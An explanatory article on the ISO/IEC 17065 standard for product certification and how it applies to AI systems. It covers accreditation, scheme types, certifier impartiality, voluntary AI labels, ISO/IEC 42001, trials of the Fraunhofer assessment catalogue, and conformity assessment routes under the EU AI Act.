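# ISO/IEC 17065 and the certification of AI products

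## How product certification works under the 2012 standard

ISO/IEC 17065 is the international standard for organisations that certify products, processes and services. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and the IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) published it in September 2012 to replace ISO/IEC Guide 65, a guide from 1996. Certifiers of radio equipment, food and building products follow it.

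The standard is part of conformity assessment, the practice of showing that something meets stated requirements. Laboratory tests and factory inspections are other forms of conformity assessment. In certification, an independent organisation, called the certification body, assesses something against the requirements and issues a certificate. ISO (2012) listed computer programs alongside engine parts and lubricants when it defined "product", so the standard has covered software from the start. Interest in using it for AI came later, especially after European accreditation bodies named it as their preferred standard for third-party assessors under the EU AI Act.

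### Who checks whom

If a company wants shops, landlords and fire authorities to believe that its smoke alarms work, it can apply to a certification body and pay for an assessment. The body must be a third party, meaning that it is independent of the maker and has no interest in the alarm as a user.

A landlord who has never heard of the certification body has little more reason to trust it than to trust the maker. Accreditation, a formal finding that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial, is meant to provide that reason. An accreditation body reads the certification body's files, interviews its staff and watches some of its assessments, then accredits it for particular kinds of work. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, while in the United States several compete.

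No higher authority oversees accreditation bodies, so they evaluate one another. Assessors from other countries examine each body, and the bodies that pass sign an agreement to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. A certificate from an accredited body in Korea should then be accepted as equivalent in Portugal. Until the end of 2025, two associations ran these agreements, the International Accreditation Forum for certification and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation for laboratories and inspection. They merged into Global ACI, which began work in January 2026, according to the Japanese Standards Association briefing *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026). Global ACI's *Newsletter* for November 2026 gives 1 May 2027 as the target date for a common recognition mark.

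Only the certification body and any laboratory it hires examine the smoke alarm. Everyone above the certification body examines that body's work. The standard does not require accreditation. ISO wrote it so that governments and others could also use it for peer assessment or to designate certifiers directly.

### Requirements for the certifier and none for the product

ISO/IEC 17065 covers the competence, consistency and impartiality of certification bodies. It does not specify how a product must perform. For example, the requirement that a smoke alarm produce at least 85 decibels at three metres comes from the European product standard EN 14604. According to its introduction, ISO/IEC 17065 also sets no requirements for certification schemes or for how people develop them.

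A certification scheme supplies the missing rules. According to the 2025 draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, the companion guide on schemes, a scheme describes the object of conformity assessment (the exact thing to which the requirements and the certificate apply), identifies the requirements, and provides the method for checking them (ISO, 2025). The scheme's owner can be a government, a trade association or the certification body itself. *ISO/IEC 17065*, a review in the trade publication In Compliance, counts more than thirty references to the scheme in the standard and gives the example of the Telecommunication Certification Body programme, under which private certifiers approve radio equipment for the American market.

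Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065 does not show how demanding a certificate is, because a competent, impartial body can apply weak requirements flawlessly. To judge that, a reader has to look at the certificate's scope, which must identify the product, the scheme, and the standards applied, with their publication dates. Under the draft guide, scheme owners should write requirements as results with limiting values and tolerances where possible, but may also use general ones such as "safe to use". Engineers settled the limiting values for smoke alarms long ago, but a newer kind of product may have no agreed values, and ISO/IEC 17065 does not supply them.

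### From application to withdrawal

Clause 7 sets out the certification process. The maker first applies (7.2) and gives the certification body the facts it needs: the alarm model, the standard to certify it against, the factories, and any outsourced work. The body then reviews the application (7.3), partly to check that it has the competence and means to do the job. It must decline if it lacks either. If it has never handled this type of product, it must record why it considers itself able to.

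The maker and the certification body also sign a legally enforceable agreement (4.1.2). The maker promises to keep meeting the requirements, give the body access to sites, records and subcontractors, log complaints, and report "without delay" any change that might affect conformity.

The body then evaluates the product (7.4). It plans the work, picks samples and gathers evidence. For a smoke alarm, that means setting test fires, measuring the sounder's output and running the battery down to see whether the low-battery warning comes in time. The body may use test results that predate the application only if it takes responsibility for them and is satisfied that whoever produced them was competent. It tells the maker about every failure it finds, and the maker can fix the alarm and submit it for further testing.

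After the evaluation, people who took no part in it review all the evidence (7.5) and decide whether to certify the product (7.6). One person may do both. The certification body can contract out the testing, but it must make the decision itself.

If the certification body decides to certify the product, it issues a certificate (7.7) and keeps a record of the certified product that others can consult (7.8). The scheme largely determines what happens next. Clause 7.9 requires surveillance, meaning repeated checks that the product still meets the requirements, if the scheme calls for it or if the maker is allowed to keep putting a certification mark on the product. A certificate for a tested sample, with no continuing use of a mark, does not necessarily require surveillance.

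Clause 7.10 covers changes to the scheme's requirements and to the certified product. If the scheme owner tightens the requirements, the certification body must inform the maker and verify that the maker has adapted. If the maker changes the product, for example by using a cheaper sensor in a smoke alarm, the body considers what the change calls for, which may be a new evaluation, review and decision, or much less. The standard sets no threshold for how large a change must be. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 leaves this to the scheme, whose rules can set out how far someone may modify the object before it needs a new assessment. This rule might well be the most important one in the scheme for a product that its maker updates every month, whereas the question comes up every few years with smoke alarms.

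When surveillance or a complaint reveals a real failure, clause 7.11 allows the body to continue the certification on conditions, such as more frequent checks, or cut its scope to remove the faulty models. The body can also suspend the certificate until the maker has fixed the problem, or withdraw it. After a suspension or withdrawal, the maker must stop using advertising that refers to the certification. The maker can appeal (7.13), and people who were not involved in the original decision must settle the appeal.

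### The standards that clause 6.2 brings in

ISO/IEC 17065 contains almost nothing on how to run a laboratory. Instead, clause 6.2 requires testing to meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories. Inspections must meet those of ISO/IEC 17020, and audits of the maker's management system must meet those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. These requirements apply whether the certification body uses its own staff or hires an outside firm.

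Because only the "applicable" requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 must be met, a certification body's own laboratory does not need separate accreditation. It must still be able to show that it meets the relevant parts of the standard, such as those on valid methods, calibrated instruments and known measurement uncertainty. The clause also lets a body rely on a client's laboratory, provided that the body manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. This is practical because makers of large or specialised equipment often own the only suitable test rig, but it also means that the client's employees help produce the evidence.

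### Types of scheme

The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 sets out seven example types of certification scheme for products, processes and services, and allows others. All seven include sample selection, evidence gathering, a review, a decision and a certificate. They differ in what the certificate covers and what happens after it is issued.

| Type | What the certificate covers | Checks after the certificate |
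|---|---|---|
| 1a | A product type, on the evidence of tested samples | None |
| 1b | One whole batch | None |
| 2 | Continuing production | Samples from the market |
| 3 | Continuing production | Samples from the factory, and assessment of the production process |
| 4 | Continuing production | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and assessment of the production process |
| 5 | Continuing production | Samples as in type 4, with assessment of production, audits of the management system, or both |
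| 6 | A service or process | Assessment of the service or process, and audits of the management system |

Type 1a is a one-off type test. The certification body tests a few alarms and certifies the design, but its attestation does not cover alarms the factory makes later. The maker may declare that those match the certified type, but the certification body does not attest to this. Type 1a also gives the maker no right to use a certification mark.

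Each form of surveillance has drawbacks. Buying alarms from shops shows how transport and storage affect them, but it is expensive, and by the time a fault appears, alarms are already installed in people's homes. Factory sampling can catch a fault before the goods leave, but it doesn't show what happens to them later. Type 4 uses both methods and may duplicate effort. ISO describes type 5, the fullest version, as an often used and well-tried model, and a separate technical report gives a worked example of it.

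### Certifying a product and certifying an organisation

Type 5 product certification borrows from management system certification, which assesses how an organisation runs its work, including who is responsible for what, how it handles complaints, and whether it audits itself and corrects its errors. The familiar example is certification to ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. Bodies that issue management system certificates follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.

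ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out a detailed audit method, including a two-stage first audit, rules for calculating how many days an audit should take, and a three-year cycle with surveillance at least once each calendar year. A certifier can use it as written to start auditing. ISO/IEC 17065 has to cover subjects as different as welding and vegetables, so it sets out a general process and leaves the details to the certification scheme.

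Management system certificates and product certificates give a buyer different assurances. A smoke alarm factory with an ISO 9001 certificate has orderly procedures, but it could follow them carefully and still make alarms that are too quiet because its specification was wrong. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore forbids putting a management system mark on a product or its packaging. A product certificate covers the alarm itself, but without factory checks it gives little assurance about the ten-thousandth unit.

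### Impartiality, and who pays

Under clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 17065, a certification body may not design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products it certifies, or offer consultancy to its clients. It must continually identify risks to its impartiality, such as those from ownership, shared staff and sales commissions, and show how it removes or reduces them. If a sister company sells consultancy, the people who review and decide on certificates must not take part in that company's work. Clause 5.2 also requires a mechanism to safeguard impartiality, usually a committee with a balance of interested parties, which can go to the authorities or the accreditation body if management ignores its advice.

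None of this addresses the largest conflict of interest, which is that the client chooses and pays the certification body and can switch to another one next year. ISO/IEC 17065 even gives "paying fees" as an example of a requirement that the client must fulfil to be certified. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that income from clients is a potential threat to impartiality. Both standards require certification bodies to manage the threat but still let clients pay them.

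The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants, all required to submit yearly audits by private auditors. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent technicians repeat the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

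Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but repeat measurements put the true share at about 59%. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Incompetence is a poor explanation for the false reports, because some auditors worked in both groups during the same season and reported honestly in one and falsely in the other.

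The experiment changed several things at once, so its results cannot separate the effect of the fee's source from that of the repeat visits. The auditors also worked under a state programme rather than ISO/IEC 17065, without oversight by an accreditation body of the kind used in the international system. A defender of accreditation can fairly argue that the study tested a weaker arrangement.

The PIP case is harder to dismiss on that ground. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, sold breast implants worldwide and for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. By the time French inspectors found out in March 2010, several hundred thousand women had the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large and well-regarded German certifier, had been the company's notified body, which is a body designated by an EU member state to carry out the assessments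 that EU product law requires. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. It did not test implants or check the purchase records, which could have shown how little approved gel the company was buying.

TÜV Rheinland argued that it too was a victim of fraud. The implant maker's staff hid the industrial gel and the paperwork before each visit, and the certifier had to assess the quality system and the design file but had no mandate to test finished implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted part of this argument in 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act once it had evidence that a device might not comply. But in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

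The certifier's defence is respectable as an account of the law, but it exposes a serious weakness in the system, since an announced visit without sampling is poor protection against a maker who is willing to lie. In the terms of ISO/IEC 17067, the assessment included a management system audit but no samples from the factory or the market. EU lawmakers seem to have reached much the same conclusion. They kept private assessors paid by their clients, but the 2017 medical device regulation requires those assessors to carry out unannounced audits, with tests of samples, at least once every five years.

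Reputation also gives certifiers some reason to be honest. Defenders of accreditation argue that a certifier sells credibility, so one that signs false certificates will lose its accreditation and its customers. That happens only if somebody discovers the false certificates. In Gujarat, nobody systematically repeated the measurements until the researchers did, and at PIP, discovery took most of a decade.

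A scheme owner can act on this evidence without breaking any rule in ISO/IEC 17065, for example by requiring unannounced visits and samples bought in shops. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 also describes "scheme integrity", in which someone repeats or closely checks a certifier's work and the scheme owner may impose consequences. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it is optional, and the draft notes the added cost.

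### The revisions under way

ISO confirmed the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17065 in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. The revision began as a short amendment, but the committee then voted to issue a consolidated new edition. JSA recorded that, as of 10 July 2026, the final draft had not yet gone to a vote. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, set 28 October as the deadline for public comment on that draft. ISO/IEC 17067 is at a similar stage. ISO lists its second edition as a final draft that will replace the 2013 text, and the European version is forecast for March 2027.

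The new ISO/IEC 17067 makes the larger change of the two, widening the guide from product certification to all kinds of conformity assessment schemes. JSA lists only modest changes to ISO/IEC 17065: newer vocabulary, a replacement for the clause on preventive actions, and updated references to other standards. None of these changes affects who chooses or pays the certifier.

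## Voluntary AI labels, pilots and draft guidance, 2018 to 2026

Certifying an AI product under ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certification scheme but no amendment to the standard. Governments, certifiers and researchers have tried to write such schemes since 2018. Much of what they produced certifies companies, or how companies work, rather than the AI itself.

### The first labels

In 2018 Australia's Chief Scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed a "Turing Certificate", a voluntary mark for consumer AI similar to the Fairtrade label. Independent auditors would have checked the developer's products and business processes, but the scheme never went beyond a proposal.

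Malta set up a Digital Innovation Authority in 2018 to certify "innovative technology arrangements", which at first meant blockchain systems. Its 2019 AI strategy extended the plan to AI. The applicant hires an auditor from the authority's register, and the authority decides based on the auditor's report. The authority's power to certify comes from Maltese statute rather than accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065.

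Danish business groups and the national consumer council launched the D-seal in 2021. It covers IT security and responsible use of data, with some criteria on algorithms and AI. The seal goes to a whole company, so it is not product certification and does not use ISO/IEC 17065.

The 2021 certification scheme from France's national testing laboratory, LNE, covers the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI, rather than the AI itself. Such a scheme can fit under ISO/IEC 17065, which applies to processes as well as products. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association came closer to a product label in 2023, when it began certifying the trustworthiness of AI products and services against its own criteria.

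In 2021, TÜV Austria, a certification company, and Johannes Kepler University Linz published a more technical proposal, a white paper on how to certify machine learning applications, starting with low-risk ones trained on labelled examples. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald could not try out its catalogue of criteria for *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) because TÜV Austria had published only a summary. A certifier may have commercial reasons for keeping its criteria private, but buyers then cannot tell how demanding the certificate is.

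### The Canadian pilot

The Standards Council of Canada, which accredits certification bodies, tried certifying organisations and products side by side. The pilot began before ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, was published in December 2023. Sartoretto's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* describes two tracks. The first used a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and the audit rules of ISO/IEC 17021-1 to assess how an organisation managed its AI. The second reviewed AI-enabled products and services along the lines of ISO/IEC 17065, with draft rules on evidence and sampling. The Council wanted to see how an organisation's controls connected to evidence from its products.

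After the pilot, the Council updated its requirements, guidance and assessor training. The pilot had shown that organisations need an inventory of the AI they use, records of where their data came from, a way to manage the risks of models they rent from other companies, and a disciplined way to handle changes. The Council also tightened its expectations for evidence and specified what auditors must know.

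The Council also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is general by design and, for riskier uses, should be paired with sector schemes that add testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety and forestry programmes do. This was a fairly large concession, since the Council was about to launch a programme based on the general standard.

MHM Advisory then became the first body the Council accredited to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, through the management system track. Sartoretto, who works in the Council's communications team, reports no accreditation for AI products and gives no figures for participants or failed assessments. The account is therefore good evidence of what the Council changed, but weak evidence of how well either track worked.

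### Why ISO/IEC 42001 spread first

ISO/IEC 42001 had an early advantage because ISO/IEC 17021-1 already provided the audit method and the industry did not have to agree on how well an AI system should perform, such as by setting limits on errors or bias. The standard requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, apply controls and keep improving.

The certificate can also cover very different products at once. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, a platform for building on generative models, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A product certifier would need separate requirements for each. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

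Certifiers also started work before their own rules were final. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, was not published until July 2025. The Canadian Council had already accredited MHM Advisory against a draft, and then moved the firm to the final text. ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). An audit team leader normally needs to have worked on three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period that can run to 2027, three audits of information security management are accepted instead, so certifiers can draw on a large existing workforce.

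Companies that guard their models closely may also find this kind of audit easier to accept. Before the audit starts, the client tells the certifier whether any relevant material, such as source code or raw data, is off limits. The certifier then judges whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, the audit has to wait until the two sides agree on access.

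This flexibility comes with a restriction, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The Danish company Auditdata (2026) received a certificate with this statement in April. It covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. The certificate shows customers that an auditor checked how Auditdata manages those uses, but gives no information about the error rate of any particular tool.

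Uptake is hard to quantify. The ISO Survey, an annual count of accredited management system certificates, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, including about 2.95 million for quality, environmental management and workplace safety. That leaves roughly 330,000 for all other standards, so certificates for AI management were at most a small part of the total.

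### Two trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, is one of the most detailed public lists of what a certifier could examine in the AI itself. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors first define the system and its boundaries, then rate how much harm a failure could do in each dimension. Where the risk is significant, they set objectives and criteria, record the measures taken, and judge whether those measures are enough. Finally, they check for conflicts between dimensions.

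Autischer and colleagues tried the catalogue on RIOT, an art installation by Karen Palmer. A viewer watches a film of a riot while a webcam records their face, and the story changes according to the emotion the software detects. The assessed part classified centred images of faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise. The artist and developers had never meant RIOT for certification, and the development team had long since moved to other work.

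The researchers chose a whole installation because the catalogue requires a defined application with a boundary between the AI and the software around it, and a neural network on its own has neither. Even with RIOT, they had to assume some details, including which trained model the installation had used.

Four dimensions were rated medium risk, but the researchers examined only reliability and fairness, to keep the work manageable. They judged that reliability could be certified if the testing and documentation were improved, but that fairness could not be certified without much more work. The developers had not defined a fairness measure or the groups to compare, so the assessors could not apply the fairness criteria.

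They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. It also relies on documents, which makes it almost unusable for a project that consists only of code. A company with trade secrets might welcome this reliance, but documents are also the easiest thing for a careless or dishonest developer to get right.

The second trial did include tests. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes how the same researchers rebuilt and improved the emotion recogniser, then assessed it again on the same two dimensions. They were certifying their own new version, so the second trial cannot count as independent confirmation of the first.

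In tests, the rebuilt baseline was right about 54% of the time, but its average confidence was only about 27%, close to the 25% of an even guess among four emotions. The earlier accuracy figures had not shown this problem. The paper presents it as proof that documentation alone can hide unreliability. The general point is sound, but the example is weaker than the paper suggests, because the original network had 15,640 trainable parameters and the rebuilt one had about 1,700. The fault may have come from the rebuild rather than from the system assessed from its documentation.

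They then enlarged the network, added training images and labelled the faces by apparent gender, race and age. The results were as follows.

| Measure | Rebuilt baseline | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% (validation images) | 68% (test images) |
| Confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy gap, women and men | Not measured | 3.6 points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.9 points |
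| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's requirements for both dimensions. It passed on reliability because its accuracy exceeded 60%, but they do not explain why that was the right threshold for reading emotions from faces. If the confidence and accuracy figures describe the same images, the improved version is also overconfident by about ten percentage points, and a stricter assessor might have failed it for that.

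The system passed on fairness although it misread more than half of the faces of people over 70. The researchers could not find more training data for that age group, and they reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience. They added that the gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses. Passing the system is defensible for an art show, but the certificate would be worth very little to anyone who did not know the system's intended use.

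The researchers valued the catalogue mainly as a development tool, because its questions had led them to add the missing data and measurements. They did not think that passing it showed compliance with the EU AI Act. The European standards meant to support the Act were unfinished, and the catalogue could not replace them.

### What a scheme can certify

The trials exposed gaps in both the catalogue and the guidance. Nobody had told scheme owners how to choose an AI property and set a limit for it. ISO/IEC 42007 is meant to help with that by applying ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide on schemes, to AI systems. Its first public outline is ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a June draft that supported the proposal to start the project. Large parts of it are notes from the drafters to one another, so it reveals more than a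 finished standard would.

The draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, robustness, truthfulness and trustworthiness. Some early readers objected that evaluating a system against all of them would take far too long. The drafters answered that each scheme owner would pick a few, and that the working group would probably shorten the list.

They also say a property can stay on it only if someone can describe that property in a measurable and assessable way, as one or more "specified requirements". Otherwise nobody can certify the property, because conformity assessment, by definition, means showing that specified requirements are met.

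Fairness in the RIOT trials illustrates the rule. Before the researchers labelled the faces, an assessor could only have said that the system seemed fair or unfair. Afterwards, the researchers could have written a requirement such as "accuracy for any two age groups must not differ by more than ten points". A certifier could have checked this requirement, and the improved system would have failed it.

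The rule allows vague requirements, since a specified requirement may be general as well as detailed. A scheme owner could write "the system shall be trustworthy" and satisfy the definition of a requirement, though this would hardly meet the drafters' call for something measurable. The rule also allows requirements that are easy to measure but don't test what matters. For example, a scheme could specify accuracy on a set of clear, well-lit faces and leave out the people for whom the system works poorly.

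An annex was meant to show how to assess each property, using a table with columns for a description, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards. In June 2024 all of those columns were empty. The drafters doubted whether the table was needed, since other AI standards might cover the same ground, but the empty columns also reflect how little assessment guidance they could yet give certifiers.

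Other parts of the draft were more developed. Under the draft, the scheme owner should ensure that the system's intended purpose and use are identified, along with the life-cycle stages the assessment covers. The certificate can name the intended users and any uses or groups for which the system is not meant. A certificate for RIOT could then have included a warning that the software was unreliable for people over 70.

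On updates, the 2024 draft said little more than "Not sure how to tackle this." It asked how far a developer could patch or improve a certified system before it needed a new assessment, whether a certificate might stay valid until the system got worse, and whether the guidance should simply tell each scheme owner to decide. ISO/IEC 17065 leaves the same question to the scheme, so the draft did not yet give scheme owners any more help on this point than they already had.

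The draft ties product certification to ISO/IEC 17065 and gives certifiers three ways to show that they meet the standard. They can be accredited, belong to a recognised group whose members assess one another, or declare their own conformity. A buyer would need to ask which of these the issuer of an AI certificate had used, because self-declaration involves no outside check on the certifier.

### The dispute over joint certification

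The most debated question in the 2024 draft was how to combine certification of an AI system as a product with certification of the organisation to ISO/IEC 42001. The draft called this combination "joint certification" and recorded four reactions to it from the drafters' colleagues in conformity assessment.

Supporters thought that certifying both the AI system and the organisation that develops, provides or uses it gave the strongest grounds for trust. A body working to ISO/IEC 17065 would certify the system, and a body working to ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 would certify the organisation.

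A second group argued that the idea wasn't new, since many product schemes already assess the maker's management system, as type 5 schemes can, and that another label would only confuse the market. The drafters replied that they didn't mind what it was called. They wanted product evaluators to closely examine the particular controls in ISO/IEC 42001, whereas an ordinary scheme may simply accept the maker's management system certificate.

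Others opposed relying on management systems at all, because an organisation using one sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, and may accept less than its customers or the public would. They thought a scheme should focus on the AI system itself.

The remaining objection was that ISO/IEC 42001 was too prominent in the draft, given the EU AI Act's requirements and the Commission's request for standards to support the Act. The objectors also thought that writing joint certification into the guide would make it less flexible. The drafters replied that many countries had no AI regulation and that the first schemes to use the guide would probably be voluntary.

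The objection about self-chosen objectives is the strongest of these, but it is most effective against a scheme that relies on the management system alone. TÜV Rheinland's audits of the implant maker PIP failed in this way. Supporters of joint certification want the product examined too. Examining both makes sense for AI because an evaluator can test only a tiny share of the inputs a system will meet, and has to rely on the developer to notice and fix problems with the rest. The danger is that a certifier with too few usable product criteria will rely on the management system certificate because it is easier to obtain.

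ISO and the IEC have since approved the basic mechanism without the label. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065 to include ISO/IEC 42001 certification and reuse its results, so the client does not pay twice for the same checks.

Work on ISO/IEC 42007 has been slow. A joint working group with members from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and from CASCO, ISO's committee on conformity assessment, is writing it. The German accreditation body DAkkS provides the project manager. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) lists the August 2026 edition as a draft open to public comment until 3 November. ISO's published scope still uses the June 2024 wording, which covers schemes for AI systems in general. DAkkS expects the finished guide in late 2027.

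## The EU AI Act and the choice of ISO/IEC 17065, 2021 to 2026

The owners of voluntary AI schemes could decide what to certify and how. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and came into force in August 2024, settles much of this by law. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment covers risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

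An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, as it does for some uses in biometrics, education and hiring. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs third-party assessment under another EU law. Article 43 sets out the assessment procedure for each kind of system. The Act does not name ISO/IEC 17065, and the standard matters only where a notified body takes part in the assessment, which is not the case for most uses in Annex III.

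### Three systems and their routes

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare faces at a stadium gate with a list of banned fans. If it has fully applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the Commission can issue instead, it may choose between two procedures. Under internal control (Annex VI), its own staff check the quality management system and the technical documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only part of them, it must use Annex VII. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

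Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that Europe might never need notified bodies specifically for AI. Biometric systems were the only Annex III systems in the draft with a route to third-party assessment, and their providers could avoid it once standards existed.

It is not yet clear whether the prediction will hold, because the standards are late. Partly for that reason, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the obligations for these systems by 16 months. If the standards are ready in time, third-party assessment of the stadium cameras will be optional. But the amendment also requires existing notified bodies for products such as lifts to apply for designation under the AI Act. Europe may therefore have many notified bodies for AI but few or none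 that assess only AI.

A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs is also in Annex III, but its provider must use internal control. The same rule covers exam marking, credit scoring and everything else in points 2 to 8 of the annex. The provider could still buy a voluntary certificate, but this would not replace its own assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that internal control involves only a one-time check of the quality management system, without the later audits that Annex VII requires.

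This difference is hard to justify by risk alone, since a popular CV-screening tool could affect far more people than cameras at a few stadiums. The Act's recitals say that third-party assessment should start narrowly for a practical reason, because certifiers have more experience with product safety than with other kinds of harm. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other uses, but must consider whether enough capable notified bodies exist.

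The last case is a factory press that uses a camera and a learning model to stop when a hand comes too close. The EU's new machinery regulation requires third-party assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A component whose model stays fixed after training may fall outside this rule. Jacobs and colleagues list three options for the maker. A notified body can examine the design, after which the maker declares that its presses match that design. The body can instead examine each press, or approve and audit the maker's quality system.

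The AI Act originally added its own requirements to whichever assessment option the maker chose. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of this arrangement, so the machinery regulation now governs the whole assessment. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices stay under Article 43(3) of the AI Act.

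### Annex VII step by step

The stadium company first applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits a list of the AI systems to be covered, the technical documentation for each, and a description of its quality management system. The body then decides whether that management system meets Article 17 of the Act (point 3 of the annex). Article 17 covers, among other things, design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and monitoring after sale.

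Next, the body examines the technical documentation of the AI system (point 4). Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the provider's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking, and it must give reasons for its request.

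If the system passes, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for AI in a regulated product, and the body can renew it after a reassessment.

The body then carries out surveillance (point 5). It audits the quality management system periodically, visits the places where the provider designs and tests its systems, and may retest the certified systems.

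These steps fit the ISO/IEC 17065 process well, but the evidence can consist largely of documents. A notified body that is satisfied with the provider's test results never has to run the system. The assessments of the implant maker PIP had a similar weakness. Annex VII gives the assessor much stronger powers to test, but it does not require unannounced visits.

### When an update needs a new assessment

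The AI Act sets a threshold for reassessing a changed product, which ISO/IEC 17065 does not. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must either affect compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

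Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning in use needs no new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. This exemption covers the stadium cameras if they adapt to new lighting within documented limits, but if the company adds a feature that reads fans' emotions, the intended purpose changes and the cameras need a new assessment.

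This rule encourages providers to plan changes in advance, but also to describe them vaguely, because the more broadly a provider describes its future changes, the fewer of them count as substantial. Under Annex VII, the notified body can resist this. The provider must report intended changes that could affect compliance or purpose, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes that decision itself. A company that replaces the language model inside its CV tool has a commercial reason to conclude that nothing substantial has changed, and an authority might not challenge that conclusion until the update is in use.

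### Why the accreditation bodies chose ISO/IEC 17065

A certifier that wants to become a notified body for AI applies to a public authority in its own country (Articles 28 to 30). Applicants usually show their competence through accreditation, though the Act also accepts other documentary evidence. If an applicant has an accreditation certificate, the Commission and other countries have two weeks to object to the designation instead of two months. Accreditation also requires a choice of standard.

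Europe's national accreditation bodies made that choice together through their association, European Accreditation. Its *EA Accreditation for Notification (AfN) Project* (2026), updated in May, names one preferred standard for each assessment procedure in EU product law. The project began because national bodies could choose different standards for the same job, which made accreditations hard to compare and could impose unequal costs on competing certifiers. Experts from the national bodies answered the same questions about each procedure, including whether a standard fitted the work and gave enough assurance.

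Most EU product laws draw on a common set of procedures called modules, lettered A to H. In module H, the notified body approves and audits the maker's quality system. Module H1 adds an examination of the product's design. European Accreditation prefers ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system certifiers, for module H, provided the auditors have specific product knowledge. It prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for module H1.

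It treats Annex VII as equivalent to H1 on the grounds that Annex VII involves "more than just a QMS [quality management system] audit", because the body also assesses technical documentation, which is part of product certification. ISO/IEC 17065 allows for both tasks, whereas ISO/IEC 17021-1 has no process for certifying a product. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German accreditation body DAkkS but wrote in a personal capacity, agree with the choice.

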